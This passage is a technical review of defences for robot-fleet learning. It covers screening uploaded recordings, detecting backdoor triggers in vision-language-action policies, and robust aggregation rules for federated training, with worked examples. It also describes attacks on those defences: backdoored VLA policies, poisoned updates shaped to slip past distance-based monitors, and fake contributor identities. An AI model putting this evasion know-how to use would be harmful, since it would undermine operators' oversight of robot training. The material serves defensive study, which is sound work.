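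The judges are more useful for choosing which recordings people should review than for admitting recordings on their own. Suppose a judge checks the 9,834 attempts of the 96-robot run, the human labels are nearly all correct, and the judge errs equally often on successes and failures. At 95.2% accuracy, it would wrongly flag about 470 labels. At 78.2%, it would wrongly flag about 2,140, or nearly 90 hours of video. Reviewers would be unable to settle some of these labels. Of 200 community videos that one person labelled for Chen, 65 were too ambiguous to label as a success or failure. A fleet should be able to mark an attempt as unknown and leave it out.

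### Limiting each robot's share

An operator can also cap how many recordings each robot contributes. This works well against accidental faults, such as a robot with a failing sensor that uploads all day. It also makes heavy poisoning harder. In a 96-robot fleet where every robot contributes equally, an attacker would need to control 20 robots to supply 20% of the data.

A cap does much less against light poisoning. The 96 robots contributed about 102 attempts each, so even an equal share was slightly more than the 1% that Huang and colleagues poisoned. Keeping each robot below 0.1% would take more than a thousand robots.

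The number of poisoned recordings may also matter more than their share. Bühler and Schutera cite research in which about 250 poisoned samples were enough to compromise language models of very different sizes. They leave open whether robot policies behave the same way. If they do, a percentage cap on each robot's contribution would give less protection as the dataset grew, because each robot could contribute more recordings. A fixed limit would be safer but would not guarantee protection. A robot that delivers a recording every four minutes can send three in 12 minutes. The cap should also apply to each person, since one person may steer or label for several robots.

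### Outlier tests and rare experience

Automatic tests can remove many damaged recordings with little effort. *AXIS* (2026) describes a system that collects demonstrations from people who steer robots through a web browser, which can introduce jitter, stalls and corrupted records. The system rejects recordings with missing fields, impossible numbers, or jumps between positions that no robot could make. It also checks whether the task was completed. Similar tests could catch crude poisoning, such as the poisoned recordings of Bühler and Schutera, in which the camera image never changes.

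More careful attacks are harder to detect. Zhang and colleagues kept their altered movements within the arm's physical limits, so a filter for excessive speed or force would not reject them. In Syeda and Elmahallawy's experiments, a standard outlier test flagged 96% to 98% of the actions produced by an earlier backdoor, but only 1% to 18% of those produced by the switchable backdoors. The test examined the trained policy's output rather than the recordings, but it shows how closely planted movements can resemble normal ones.

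*Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (2026) describes an attack that is even harder to screen for. Some developers use recordings to train a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next, and then use that model to generate artificial experience for the policy. The attacker supplies recordings that are safe, look good and would produce a sound policy if used to train it directly. The harm appears only in the artificial experience, so the operator has to screen that as well.

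Recordings from a miscalibrated camera also pass most of these tests. Suppose someone bumps a robot's camera and turns it five degrees. The signature is genuine, the software is intact, the movements are smooth and the success labels may all be correct. But objects now appear in a different place relative to the arm, and the policy may learn to reach for the wrong spot. Staff can detect the problem by comparing where the gripper appears in the image with where the joint positions put it. A small mismatch in one recording is weak evidence, but if every recording from one robot since Tuesday shows the same mismatch, its camera has almost certainly moved, and staff can correct or set aside that batch.

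Strict outlier tests can remove useful recordings because rare experience looks much like bad experience. Suppose 10,000 recordings include three poisoned ones, and a test catches all three but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. If the system deletes everything it flags, the fleet loses about 100 genuine recordings. These would be the least typical ones, such as a recovery from a half-dropped lid or a first encounter with new packaging. The 96-robot system needs such recordings when it searches for successes that resemble a failure.

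Research on choosing training data gives some support to this worry. *CUPID* (2025) found that some intuitive measures of quality produced worse robot policies than choosing demonstrations at random. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) used influence functions, which estimate how much each recording reduces the policy's error on a small set of trusted examples. In its simplest form, the method favoured near-duplicates and missed many situations. When the researchers instead scored each recorded moment by the one trusted example it helped most, the method filtered out failed demonstrations and improved the policy.

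The trusted examples also need protection. *SAGE* (2026), a study of machine learning in general, cites tests of five defences that compare new data with a trusted set. Their performance collapsed when less than 1% of that set was poisoned. A single poisoned image among 100 made one detector perform worse than guessing. Operators would do best to record the trusted set themselves and keep it separate from the fleet's uploads.

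It also makes sense to hold unusual recordings for review instead of deleting them. In the example above, a person could watch all 103 flagged recordings in about four hours. A held recording could also be accepted if a different robot, with a different operator, later handled the same situation in a similar way.

### Looking for triggers in the trained policy

If a poisoned recording gets through, the backdoor may still be detectable in the policy's internal signals. *TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) monitors these signals while the policy runs. In the paper's experiments, a visual trigger made the policy's uncertainty unusually even across the image, and the detector compares this pattern with clean runs. It detected 99.5% of triggered runs for one backdoor and 100% for another, with no false alarms in 2,000 clean runs for each. The system then paints over the suspicious patch before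 the image reaches the policy. On a real robot arm, this raised success with the trigger present from 1 in 30 to 15 in 30 on one task and 24 in 30 on another.

The detector from Fu and colleagues did far worse against other kinds of backdoor. *TMT* (2026) compared eleven detectors on simulated tasks that were absent from their training. Theirs again caught every run with a backdoor that disrupts the task. With a backdoor that sends the robot after a different object, which leaves its movements much like those of a normal run, it flagged 18% of triggered runs and 51% of clean ones.

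*TMT*'s own detector caught 83.4% of those runs, with false alarms on 8.6% of clean ones. It also caught 73.6% of runs with a backdoor that opens the gripper, with no false alarms. For these results, the detector already had data from one incident with the backdoor, on a familiar task, and used it to select which layer of the network to monitor. Without the component that monitors this layer, it caught only 15.2% of the gripper runs.

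All of these detectors work only when the trigger appears, and the operator may not know what the trigger is before a release. Syeda and Elmahallawy found two tests that exposed their switchable backdoors in SmolVLA. One repeats the same input to see whether the odd response returns, and the other measures how far the policy's actions shift. But the tester must already have the trigger to run either test. A clean result from any of these methods is therefore weak evidence that a policy has no backdoor.

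The detectors may be more useful for monitoring a fleet at work. They need access to the policy's internal signals, which an operator has if it runs the policy in its own data centre. At a false-alarm rate of 8.6%, staff of the 96-robot fleet would have had to investigate about 840 clean runs in one working day.

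## Combining robots' model changes so that a few bad ones cannot steer the result

In federated learning, the server has no recordings to screen, so its main protection is the aggregation rule, which should give a sound result even when a few contributions are harmful.

### What each site sends

Federated training of large robot policies is still new. Duan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Open Testbed for Federated Fine-Tuning*, built a system called DECENT-VLA and used it to fine-tune three pre-trained models. Each round, the server first sends the shared weights to every site. Each site trains them on its own demonstrations for 250 steps, then returns the change in the weights and the number of samples it used. The server averages the changes, giving more influence to sites that used more samples, and adds the result to the shared weights.

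A change to every weight of the VLA model π0.5 is 7.24 gigabytes. Sites can instead train a small set of added weights and send 0.24 gigabytes. With eight simulated sites, the federated policy succeeded in 97.5% of attempts on the LIBERO tasks with either method, compared with 97.0% for a policy trained on pooled demonstrations. On real arms at three sites, the federated policy succeeded in 43.3% of attempts and the pooled one in 67.8%, probably because the arms' calibration and surroundings differed.

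*ForgeVLA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) replaces plain averaging on the server, which can cancel model changes that point in opposite directions. The server instead looks for a combined change that preserves each site's direction as far as possible while staying close to the average. Along with its model changes, each site sends a summary of how its model represents each task internally. With ten simulated sites, the full method succeeded in 55.2% of attempts on one set of LIBERO tasks, compared with 28.8% for plain averaging.

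Both rules are meant to get the most out of honest sites, and neither protects against a harmful one. In DECENT-VLA, a dishonest site could gain influence by overstating its sample count. ForgeVLA's formula could help an attacker. If one of ten equally weighted sites sends a small harmful change in a direction that no other site uses, plain averaging shrinks it to a tenth of its size, but ForgeVLA may keep most of it.

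### Why one contributor can control an average

*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) sets out the threat model that most later work uses. At most $f$ of the $n$ contributors are Byzantine, and the server is honest but does not know which ones they are. The Byzantine contributors know the aggregation rule, can see what everyone else sends, and can work together. Few real attackers would know this much, but a rule that withstands such an attacker also withstands weaker ones and ordinary faults.

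The limit $f$ is of little use unless the server also checks signatures, as it would for recordings. Without that check, one attacker could impersonate more than $f$ robots.

Under this threat model, a single Byzantine contributor can set a plain average to any value it likes. If the others send $x_1,\dots,x_{n-1}$ and the attacker wants the average to be $U$, it sends

$$x_n = nU - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} x_i.$$

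Suppose five honest robots propose changing one model parameter by 0.8, 0.95, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3. A sixth robot can make the average −10 by sending −65.15. Blanchard and colleagues proved that a single contributor can control the result in the same way under any fixed weighting that gives every contributor a nonzero weight.

Now suppose two Byzantine robots each send −20. The honest average is 1.03, which is what the server would compute if it could exclude those two values. The plain average of all seven is −4.98, so the weight moves in the wrong direction. Between 2017 and 2021, researchers developed the main alternatives to averaging, and these seven numbers illustrate how they differ.

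### Taking the middle value of each weight

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed two rules that handle each weight separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each weight $k$:

$$g_k = \operatorname{median}(x_{1,k},\dots,x_{n,k}).$$

In the example, the sorted values are −20, −20, 0.8, 0.95, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3, so the median is 0.95. It would still be 0.95 if the attackers sent −20 million instead. If the robot that sent 1.3 also turned bad and sent −20, the median would be 0.8, which is still a value that an honest robot proposed. If a fourth robot turned bad and sent −20, the median would be −20.

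The median therefore tolerates any $f$ below $n/2$, and no rule can tolerate more. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023) note in *Fixing by Mixing* that resilience is impossible in general once half the contributors are Byzantine. If a federation has only two sites and they disagree, for example, the server cannot tell which is honest, so no rule can tolerate a bad site. A federation of three can tolerate at most one.

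The trimmed mean removes the $b$ largest and $b$ smallest values for each weight and averages the rest:

$$g_k = \frac{1}{n-2b}\sum_{i \in \text{middle}} x_{i,k}.$$

With $b = 2$, the server drops both −20s, but also the honest 1.1 and 1.3. The remaining values, 0.8, 0.95 and 1.0, average 0.92. This is a little worse than the median here, because all the bad values were on one side. The rule also tolerates any $f$ below $n/2$, as long as $b$ is at least $f$.

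For a model with $d$ weights, the computation needed for the median grows in proportion to $dn$, and for the trimmed mean in proportion to $dn \log n$, because the trimmed mean requires sorting. Memory may be a bigger problem than arithmetic. If 96 robots each sent a full π0.5 change, the server would receive about 695 gigabytes per round. Sending only the small set of added weights would reduce this to 23 gigabytes.

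Handling each weight separately can also produce a combination that no robot proposed. Suppose three honest robots each want to raise a different one of three weights by 1 and leave the other two alone. The median change for every weight is zero, so the policy doesn't change.

### Comparing whole model changes

Other rules treat each model change as a single point in a space with $d$ dimensions. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the contributions:

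$$g = \arg\min_z \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert z - x_i \rVert.$$

With only one model weight, this is the ordinary median, 0.95. With many, there is no formula for it, so Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui approximate it by repeated averaging (*Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, 2019). The server starts from an estimate and weights each contribution by one divided by its distance from that estimate, using a minimum distance to avoid dividing by zero. The weighted average becomes the new estimate. If the server starts from the plain average, −4.98, the first three passes give −1.87, −0.24 and 0.49, and further passes approach 0.95. The computation needed for each pass grows with $dn$.

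The geometric median tolerates bad contributors with up to half of the total weight, and the server does not need to know $f$. It also works with secure aggregation, a form of encryption that lets the server see only the combined result. Pillutla and colleagues estimate that this takes three times as much communication as plain averaging. But their method assumes that even robots that send bad changes follow the protocol in every pass. A fully Byzantine robot could break the method by deviating from the protocol.

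Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed in 2017, chooses one contribution and discards the rest. A simple version would choose the contribution with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, but two attackers could defeat it by working together. In the example, one could send −20 and the other −2.475, which would then be the exact average of all seven values. The server would choose −2.475 because the average always has the smallest total squared distance.

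Krum avoids this by counting only near neighbours. The score of contribution $i$ is

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert^2,$$

where $N_i$ contains the $n-f-2$ other contributions closest to it. The server chooses the contribution with the lowest score. With $n = 7$ and $f = 2$, each score uses three neighbours:

| Contribution | Three nearest others | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.95, 1.0, 1.1 | 0.1525 |
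| 0.95 | 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 | 0.0475 |
| 1.0 | 0.95, 1.1, 0.8 | 0.0525 |
| 1.1 | 1.0, 0.95, 1.3 | 0.0725 |
| 1.3 | 1.1, 1.0, 0.95 | 0.2525 |
| −20 (both) | −20, 0.8, 0.95 | About 872 |

Krum therefore selects 0.95. The two attackers send identical updates, but each would need two more attackers to fill its list of neighbours with matching updates.

The original proof requires $2f + 2 < n$, so a group needs at least five contributors to tolerate one bad one. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) describes a variant that counts $n-f-1$ neighbours and tolerates any $f$ below $n/2$. The difference matters for a handful of sites but hardly at all for 96 robots, where the number of bad robots tolerated rises from 46 to 47.

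Krum compares every pair of contributions, so its computation time grows with $dn^2$. For 96 robots, that is a manageable 4,560 comparisons. Blanchard and colleagues also considered searching every possible group of $n-f$ contributions for the most tightly packed one, but with 96 robots and $f = 10$, there are about 11 trillion groups, too many to search in practice.

Multi-Krum wastes less of the honest robots' work. In its usual form, it computes the same kind of score and averages the $m$ contributions with the lowest scores:

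$$g = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i \in \text{lowest } m} x_i.$$

With $m = n - f = 5$, it keeps exactly the five honest values in the example and returns their average, 1.03. It works this well only because the attackers sent such extreme values. It needs about as much computation as Krum.

### Limiting how far each contribution can pull

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, keep every contribution but limit its influence. Their rule, centred clipping, starts from a reference point $v$, normally the combined result of the previous round. It shortens any contribution that lies more than a radius $\tau$ from $v$, then averages:

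$$v_{\text{new}} = v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - v)\min\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert x_i - v\rVert}\right).$$

Take $v = 1.0$ and $\tau = 0.5$. The honest robots are all within the radius, and their differences from $v$ add up to 0.15. Each attacker is 21 below $v$, so the server clips its difference to $-0.5$. The result is $1.0 + (0.15 - 1.0)/7$, or about 0.88. Whatever the two attackers send, they can add at most $2 \times 0.5 / 7$, about 0.14, to the result's distance from $v$.

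The reference point $v$ has to be reasonably good. If it were 0, the rule would clip the honest robots' changes as well and return 0.21. The server can repeat the calculation with the new $v$, but Karimireddy and colleagues found that one pass was usually enough. They got good accuracy on an image-recognition task with radii of 0.1, 10 and 1,000. In their full method, each contributor sends a running average of its recent changes, which contains less random noise than a single change.

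The computation required for clipping grows with $dn$, and the method is compatible with secure aggregation. If each robot clips its own update, though, the system has to verify that it did, since a Byzantine robot could skip the step.

The proof for clipping applies only when at most 10% of contributors are bad, which excludes the seven-robot example, where the share is 29%. The proof also contains a constant of 4,000, which makes it useless for predicting the size of the error. The experiments tested higher shares, with 5 of 25 contributors Byzantine in most tests and 11 of 25 in one. Clipping gave the best accuracy in almost every case, but these tests used image recognition, and robot policies may behave differently.

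### What a robustness guarantee covers

The guarantees for these rules limit how far the result can be from the honest average. The limit has to depend on how much the honest contributions vary, because attackers have more room to hide when honest robots disagree. Allouah and colleagues call a rule $F$ $(f,\kappa)$-robust if, for any contributions and any group $S$ of $n-f$ of them,

$$\lVert F(x_1,\dots,x_n) - \bar{x}_S \rVert^2 \le \kappa \cdot \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S}\lVert x_i - \bar{x}_S\rVert^2.$$

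Here $\bar{x}_S$ is the average of the group. The left side is the squared error, and the right side is $\kappa$ times the group's variance. The condition must hold for every possible group because the server cannot identify the honest one.

A rule that satisfies this condition for one value of $\kappa$ also satisfies it for every larger value, which makes published figures hard to compare. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines the robustness coefficient $\kappa^*$ as the smallest value that works. It is the worst-case ratio of squared error to the variance among honest updates, so lower is better.

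In the seven-robot example, the honest variance is 0.0276. The median and Krum each miss the honest average by 0.08, so the ratio of their squared error to that variance is 0.23. The ratio is 0.47 for the trimmed mean, 0.83 for clipping and about 1,300 for the plain average. These ratios are for one crude attack, whereas $\kappa^*$ is for the worst possible attack.

No rule can have a $\kappa^*$ below $f/(n-2f)$, which is 0.67 for seven robots of which two are Byzantine. Suppose five robots send 0 and two send 1. If the two that sent 1 are Byzantine, the honest robots all sent 0, so a robust rule has to return 0. If the Byzantine robots are instead two of those that sent 0, the honest values are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1, with an average of 0.4 and a variance of 0.24. The server receives the same seven numbers in both cases, so it returns 0 again. Its squared error is then 0.16, which is 0.67 times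 the variance.

Bareilles and colleagues gave the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust at all, although practitioners had long preferred it to Krum. They did not find the exact coefficients, only limits on each side:

| Contributors | Smallest possible $\kappa^*$ for any rule | Krum | Multi-Krum, $m = n-f$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $n = 7$, $f = 2$ | 0.67 | 1.5 to 9.71 | 2.67 to 7.13 |
| $n = 96$, $f = 10$ | 0.13 | 1.21 to 6.60 | 0.53 to 2.68 |

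Multi-Krum has the better upper limit in both rows, but the ranges overlap, so the proof does not show which rule is more robust. For seven robots, the worst known case is worse for Multi-Krum. Suppose two honest robots send −1, three send 0, and two attackers send slightly less than 1. The attackers get slightly better scores than the honest robots at −1, so Multi-Krum averages their values with the zeros and returns about 0.4. Krum would return 0, which is closer to the honest average of −0.4.

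For the other rules, Allouah and colleagues give limits that leave out constant factors. The trimmed mean's limit falls towards zero as $f$ becomes small relative to $n$, unlike those for the median, geometric median and Krum. Even with no attackers, a median can lie as much as one standard deviation from the average. This difference favours the trimmed mean in a large fleet where few robots are likely to be bad.

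The same coefficient also gives a limit for training as a whole. Suppose the contributors send exact gradients, the directions in which small changes to the weights raise the error fastest. If $G^2$ limits the variance of the honest gradients, then after $T$ rounds the best point found satisfies

$$\lVert \text{honest gradient} \rVert^2 \le 4\kappa G^2 + \frac{C}{T},$$

where $C$ depends on the starting point and the shape of the error surface. If the honest robots have identical data, $G$ is zero, and training can reach a point where no small adjustment would help, despite the attackers. If their data differ, some error may remain however long training lasts.

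This theorem does not apply directly to DECENT-VLA, where each site sends the result of 250 training steps rather than a single gradient. It also does not predict whether a robot will drop a lid, so a small, carefully chosen change could stay within the guarantee and still do harm.

The variance in the definition can also become very large for a model with many weights, because it adds up the disagreement over every weight. According to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022), the error of the coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean can, in the worst case, exceed the best achievable by a factor of $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of weights. For the 120 million weights in the smaller π0.5 update, that factor is about 11,000. Real model changes are unlikely to be that unfavourable, but a proof made for a few weights gives little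 assurance at this scale.

### Choosing a rule and setting f

| Rule | Bad contributors tolerated | What the operator must set | Cost grows with | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | None | Nothing | $dn$ | −4.98 |
| Coordinate-wise median | Fewer than $n/2$ | Nothing | $dn$ | 0.95 |
| Trimmed mean | Fewer than $n/2$ | Number to trim | $dn\log n$ | 0.92 |
| Geometric median | Less than half the weight | Number of passes | $dn$ per pass | 0.95 |
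| Krum | Fewer than $(n-2)/2$ | $f$ | $dn^2$ | 0.95 |
| Multi-Krum | Fewer than $n/2$ in the 2026 proof | $f$ and $m$ | $dn^2$ | 1.03 |
| Centred clipping | Up to $n/10$ in the proof | Radius and starting point | $dn$ per pass | 0.88 |

For a large fleet of similar robots, the trimmed mean is a sensible first choice because it averages most of the contributions and its guarantee improves as the share of bad robots falls. Clipping or the geometric median suits an operator who needs secure aggregation. The median is useful when the operator has no good estimate of $f$. Krum is harder to recommend because it keeps only one robot's contribution and discards the rest.

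The operator has to choose $f$ as a planning assumption. Setting it too low can be as bad as having no defence. If the server in the example trims only one value from each end, one −20 remains and the result is −3.23. Setting it too high can also be dangerous. If Krum ran on the seven values with $f = 4$, which is outside the range that the proof allows, each score would use only one neighbour. The two attackers' values are identical, so both would score zero and Krum would select one of them.

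Faults also tend to come in groups. A bad camera driver installed on 30 robots can produce 30 bad contributions at once, so $f$ should be at least as large as the biggest group that could fail together. In the 96-robot run described earlier, 22 robots had incidents in one working day, which gives a rough idea of how common ordinary faults are. Many of those incidents probably stopped a robot from sending anything without corrupting its data, but an operator could still allow for all of them by setting $f = 22$, since 22 is well below half of 96. The trimmed mean would then average the middle 52 values for each weight.

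In many federated systems, the server uses only a random subset of contributors in each round, and $f$ has to hold for that subset. Suppose 20 of 96 robots are bad and the server draws 10 at random. At least half of those 10 will be bad in about 3% of rounds, and no aggregation rule can be relied on in those rounds. Drawing larger groups makes this much rarer.

Some newer methods try to avoid choosing $f$. Shome and Eiers (2026), in *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning*, point out that a server generally does not know how many contributors are malicious. Their server compresses each model change, measures how the compression distorts it, and gives less weight to changes that respond differently from the majority. It then takes a weighted median. The method still needs a majority of contributors to be honest. With 9 of 25 contributors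 malicious and similar data at each, it had the highest accuracy in 7 of 18 tests and was within 1.7 percentage points of the best method in the others.

### The cost when every robot is honest

A robust rule discards or shrinks unusual contributions even when all of them are honest. One drawback is lost precision. If the robots' changes differ only by random, bell-shaped noise, the median of 100 contributions is about as precise as the average of 64. Krum is less precise still, because its result is a single robot's contribution with all its noise, whereas averaging 96 robots' contributions would reduce the noise almost tenfold.

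Some loss is unavoidable for any rule that protects against attackers. Yin and colleagues showed that, for a standard class of learning problems, the error cannot be smaller than roughly

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{s}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{sn}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of Byzantine contributors and $s$ is the number of samples each contributor holds. Adding robots reduces the second term but not the first, if the share of bad ones stays the same. Collecting more data on each robot reduces both.

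More seriously, the result can be wrong in a consistent direction. Karimireddy and colleagues showed this with handwritten digits, 16 contributors and no attackers. They made each digit half as common as the one before and distributed the images at random, so every contributor drew on the same mix. The median and geometric median reached about 75% accuracy, the share of the two most common digits, because the system had learned only those two. Krum failed in the same way, but the trimmed mean and clipping did not.

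A robot fleet that combines updates with a median or trimmed mean could lose rare skills. Suppose 5 of 96 robots have met a new kind of packaging and propose raising a certain weight by 1, while the other 91 propose no change. The plain average is 0.052, so the policy learns a little in each round. The median is zero. The trimmed mean with $f = 5$ is also zero, because it removes all five nonzero proposals. With $f = 2$, it keeps three of them and returns 0.033, but it would also let through part of an attack by more than two robots.

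## Attacks that robust aggregation misses, and the defences added to it

Robust aggregation rules work well against a robot that sends −20 when the others send about 1, but much less well against one that sends a plausible value.

### Harmful changes that look normal

In the seven-robot example, the five honest robots send 0.8, 0.95, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3, which average 1.03. Suppose the two bad robots both copy the lowest honest value, 0.8. Each 0.8 then has two neighbours with the same value, so its Krum score falls to 0.0225, less than half the next lowest score, and Krum returns 0.8.

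| Rule | Result if the bad robots send −20 | Result if they send 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −4.98 | 0.96 |
| Median | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Krum | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Multi-Krum | 1.03 | 0.87 |
| Centred clipping | 0.88 | 0.96 |

The plain average, which was useless against −20, now comes closest to 1.03, along with clipping, which leaves all seven values as they are.

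An error of 0.23 in one round would hardly matter, but the bad robots can repeat it in every round. The attack can also reverse the direction of learning. Suppose the honest robots send −0.1, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 for another weight, an average of 0.13. If the bad robots copy −0.1, Krum lowers a weight that four of the five honest robots would raise. Over 100 such rounds, the weight would move by −10 instead of +13. The honest robots would probably send larger corrections as the weight moved away from the value that suits their data. This would slow the drift, but the weight could still settle at the wrong value. Xie, Fang and Gong argue in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* that earlier attacks were weaker than they could have been because their effects cancelled out from one round to the next.

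A real model has millions of weights, which gives an attacker more room. Suppose the honest changes scatter independently around their average, with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ for each of $d$ weights. Two honest robots are then typically $\sigma\sqrt{2d}$ apart. A bad robot that shifts every weight by $c\sigma$ from the honest average is about

$$\sigma\sqrt{d(1+c^2)}$$

from each honest robot. For any $c$ up to 1, that is no further than the honest robots are from one another. The bad robot can therefore push every weight by a full standard deviation in a harmful direction, and a test of distance will not single it out.

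*A Little Is Enough* (2019) introduced this approach, using small changes to many weights to disrupt training or plant a backdoor. A later attack, Min-Max, shifts the bad change as far as it can without making it the most distant one. In the seven-robot example, the honest values are at most 0.5 apart, so 0.8 is the lowest value Min-Max would allow.

These attacks usually depend on the bad contributors sharing information, so that they can estimate how much honest changes vary and send matching changes. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) showed that an attack can work without this sharing and without knowledge of the server's defences. Each compromised device trains normally, then pushes its model change in a direction that undoes the learning. It decides how far to push from how much the shared model has been changing between rounds, which every contributor can see.

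With 20% of contributors compromised, the stronger version of XFED reduced plain averaging's accuracy on handwritten digits by 81 percentage points, from 95%. Accuracy fell by only 12 to 15 points with the median, trimmed mean and Multi-Krum. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of photographs, it fell by 26, 51 and 22 points respectively. Some more elaborate defences did worse than these basic rules. FLAME, which clusters contributions, lost 79 points on the digits, and compromising 5% of contributors was enough to break it and four others. All of these tests used classification, mostly with similar data on every device, so the figures may not apply to robot policies.

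The design still matters for fleets because malware delivered in a bad software update could put the same instructions on hundreds of robots, and an operator looking for suspicious traffic between them would find none.

### Backdoors and false identities

A contributor can plant a backdoor by training on poisoned recordings and sending only the resulting model change, so the server never sees the recordings. In the crudest version, the attacker multiplies the change by the number of contributors so that it survives averaging. With 96 robots, the change would be 96 times its natural size, so a simple size limit would stop it. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* that such scaling also noticeably harms ordinary accuracy, so a careful attacker would instead send small changes over many rounds.

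The mathematical guarantees for robust rules don't rule out backdoors. They limit how far training ends from a good solution on the honest robots' data, which don't contain the trigger, so a policy with a backdoor can satisfy them completely. Many tests of defences also leave out backdoors. Shome and Eiers, for example, exclude them from the attacks that their compression method is meant to stop.

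Every robust rule also fails once bad contributors make up half of the total, and an attacker may reach that share by inventing contributors. If anyone could join a 96-robot federation by opening an account, 96 simulated robots would be enough. Secret keys in tamper-resistant chips make this much harder, but they do not limit the influence of a customer who owns 30 real robots with 30 valid keys. The server could combine the updates from each owner's robots into one before applying the robust rule, but an owner with one robot would then have as much influence as an owner with 30.

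FoolsGold, an older defence against false identities, compares contributors with one another and gives less weight to those that send unusually similar changes, on the assumption that they share a controller. In the tests by Mouri and colleagues, it lost 36 points on the digits and 54 on CIFAR-10. It did badly when there were few attackers, better when there were more, and worse again when their share was high. In a robot fleet it could also penalise honest machines, because 30 robots doing the same job in the same warehouse would naturally send similar changes.

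### Robots that do different work

Most of these rules rely on honest contributors having similar data. Suppose one hospital's robots handle glass vials while every other site's robots handle cardboard boxes. A strict filter would discard the hospital's changes, as it would those from the five robots with new packaging. A looser filter would make it easier for a faulty or malicious robot's changes to pass undetected.

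No algorithm can avoid this completely. Allouah and colleagues set out a lower limit on the error that remains after training, measured by the squared gradient on the honest data. In general it cannot fall below a constant times

$$\frac{f}{n}\,G^2,$$

where $G^2$ limits the variance among the honest gradients, as before. If the honest sites' gradients differ by twice as much, the unavoidable error is four times as large.

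The server can make the contributions more alike before it applies a robust rule. In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) proposed randomly dividing the contributions into small groups, averaging each group and applying the rule to the averages. With groups of two, a hospital's unusual change is averaged with one other contribution before the rule is applied.

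A bad change also contaminates its whole group. With groups of two, the seven robots form three pairs and one single. The two bad robots fall into the same pair in only one round out of seven, and in the other six, half of the four groups are bad and no aggregation rule can be relied on. More generally, Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* that groups of two can halve the share of bad contributors that a rule tolerates, from a half to a quarter.

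Allouah and colleagues proposed nearest-neighbour mixing, which is deterministic. The server replaces each contribution with the average of the $n-f$ contributions nearest to it, including the contribution itself, and then applies the robust rule. In the example with two bad robots at 0.8, each average covers five values, and Krum returns 0.87 instead of 0.80. The median gets slightly worse, falling from 0.95 to 0.93 or 0.87, depending on how the server breaks a tie.

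Allouah and colleagues compared the two remedies on handwritten digits. Four of the 17 contributors were bad, and the data differed greatly from one contributor to another. The table gives each method's accuracy under the most damaging of five attacks. Without any attack, accuracy was 98.0%.

| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With nearest-neighbour mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
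| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |

These are the best accuracies at any point in training, so they overstate every method's performance. Mixing still has a clear lead, and bucketing lowered the geometric median's worst-case accuracy. The proven benefit of mixing is more limited than the experimental one. Wang and colleagues guarantee an improvement only when the share of bad contributors is below $\kappa/(8+9\kappa)$, where $\kappa$ is the rule's robustness coefficient. That limit is never more than one in nine, and for a rule with $\kappa = 1$ it is about 6%, or at most five robots in a fleet of 96.

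Wang and colleagues also re-examined centred clipping and proved that it can tolerate any share of bad contributors below a half. The original proof covered only shares up to a tenth. However, the radius in their proof depends on the honest average and spread, which a server can only estimate. They also found that a clipped outlier still biases the result, and that this bias grows with the differences between honest sites and builds up over rounds. Their own rule ignores anything beyond the radius. With the two bad robots at −20, a reference point of 1.0 and a radius of 0.5, it gives 1.02 on the first pass and then approaches 1.03, while clipping gave 0.88. If the bad robots send 0.8 instead, it does no better than clipping, because both values are inside the radius. It would also ignore the hospital's vials completely if they fell outside the radius.

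### Other evidence about contributors

Since the changes alone may not reveal an attacker, several defences bring in other evidence. FLTrust uses a small trusted dataset at the server. In each round, the server trains on this set itself and obtains a reference change $g_0$. It then gives each contribution $g_i$ a trust score based on the angle $\theta_i$ between the two, rescales the contribution to the length of the reference, and takes a weighted average:

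$$t_i = \max(0, \cos\theta_i), \qquad g = \frac{\sum_i t_i\,\frac{\lVert g_0\rVert}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\,g_i}{\sum_i t_i}.$$

A contribution in the same direction as the reference gets full weight, one at 60 degrees gets half, and one at 90 degrees or more gets none. An attacker gains nothing by sending a huge contribution, because the server rescales it.

FLTrust was the most reliable defence against XFED. It lost 1.8 to 8.8 points across eight tests, and Mouri and colleagues recommend it wherever an operator can collect trusted data. Without such data, they suggest Multi-Krum if fewer than 20% of contributors are bad. But the trusted set must be representative. When they skewed the set's mix of categories in a test on shopping records, accuracy fell from 73.9% to 61.9%.

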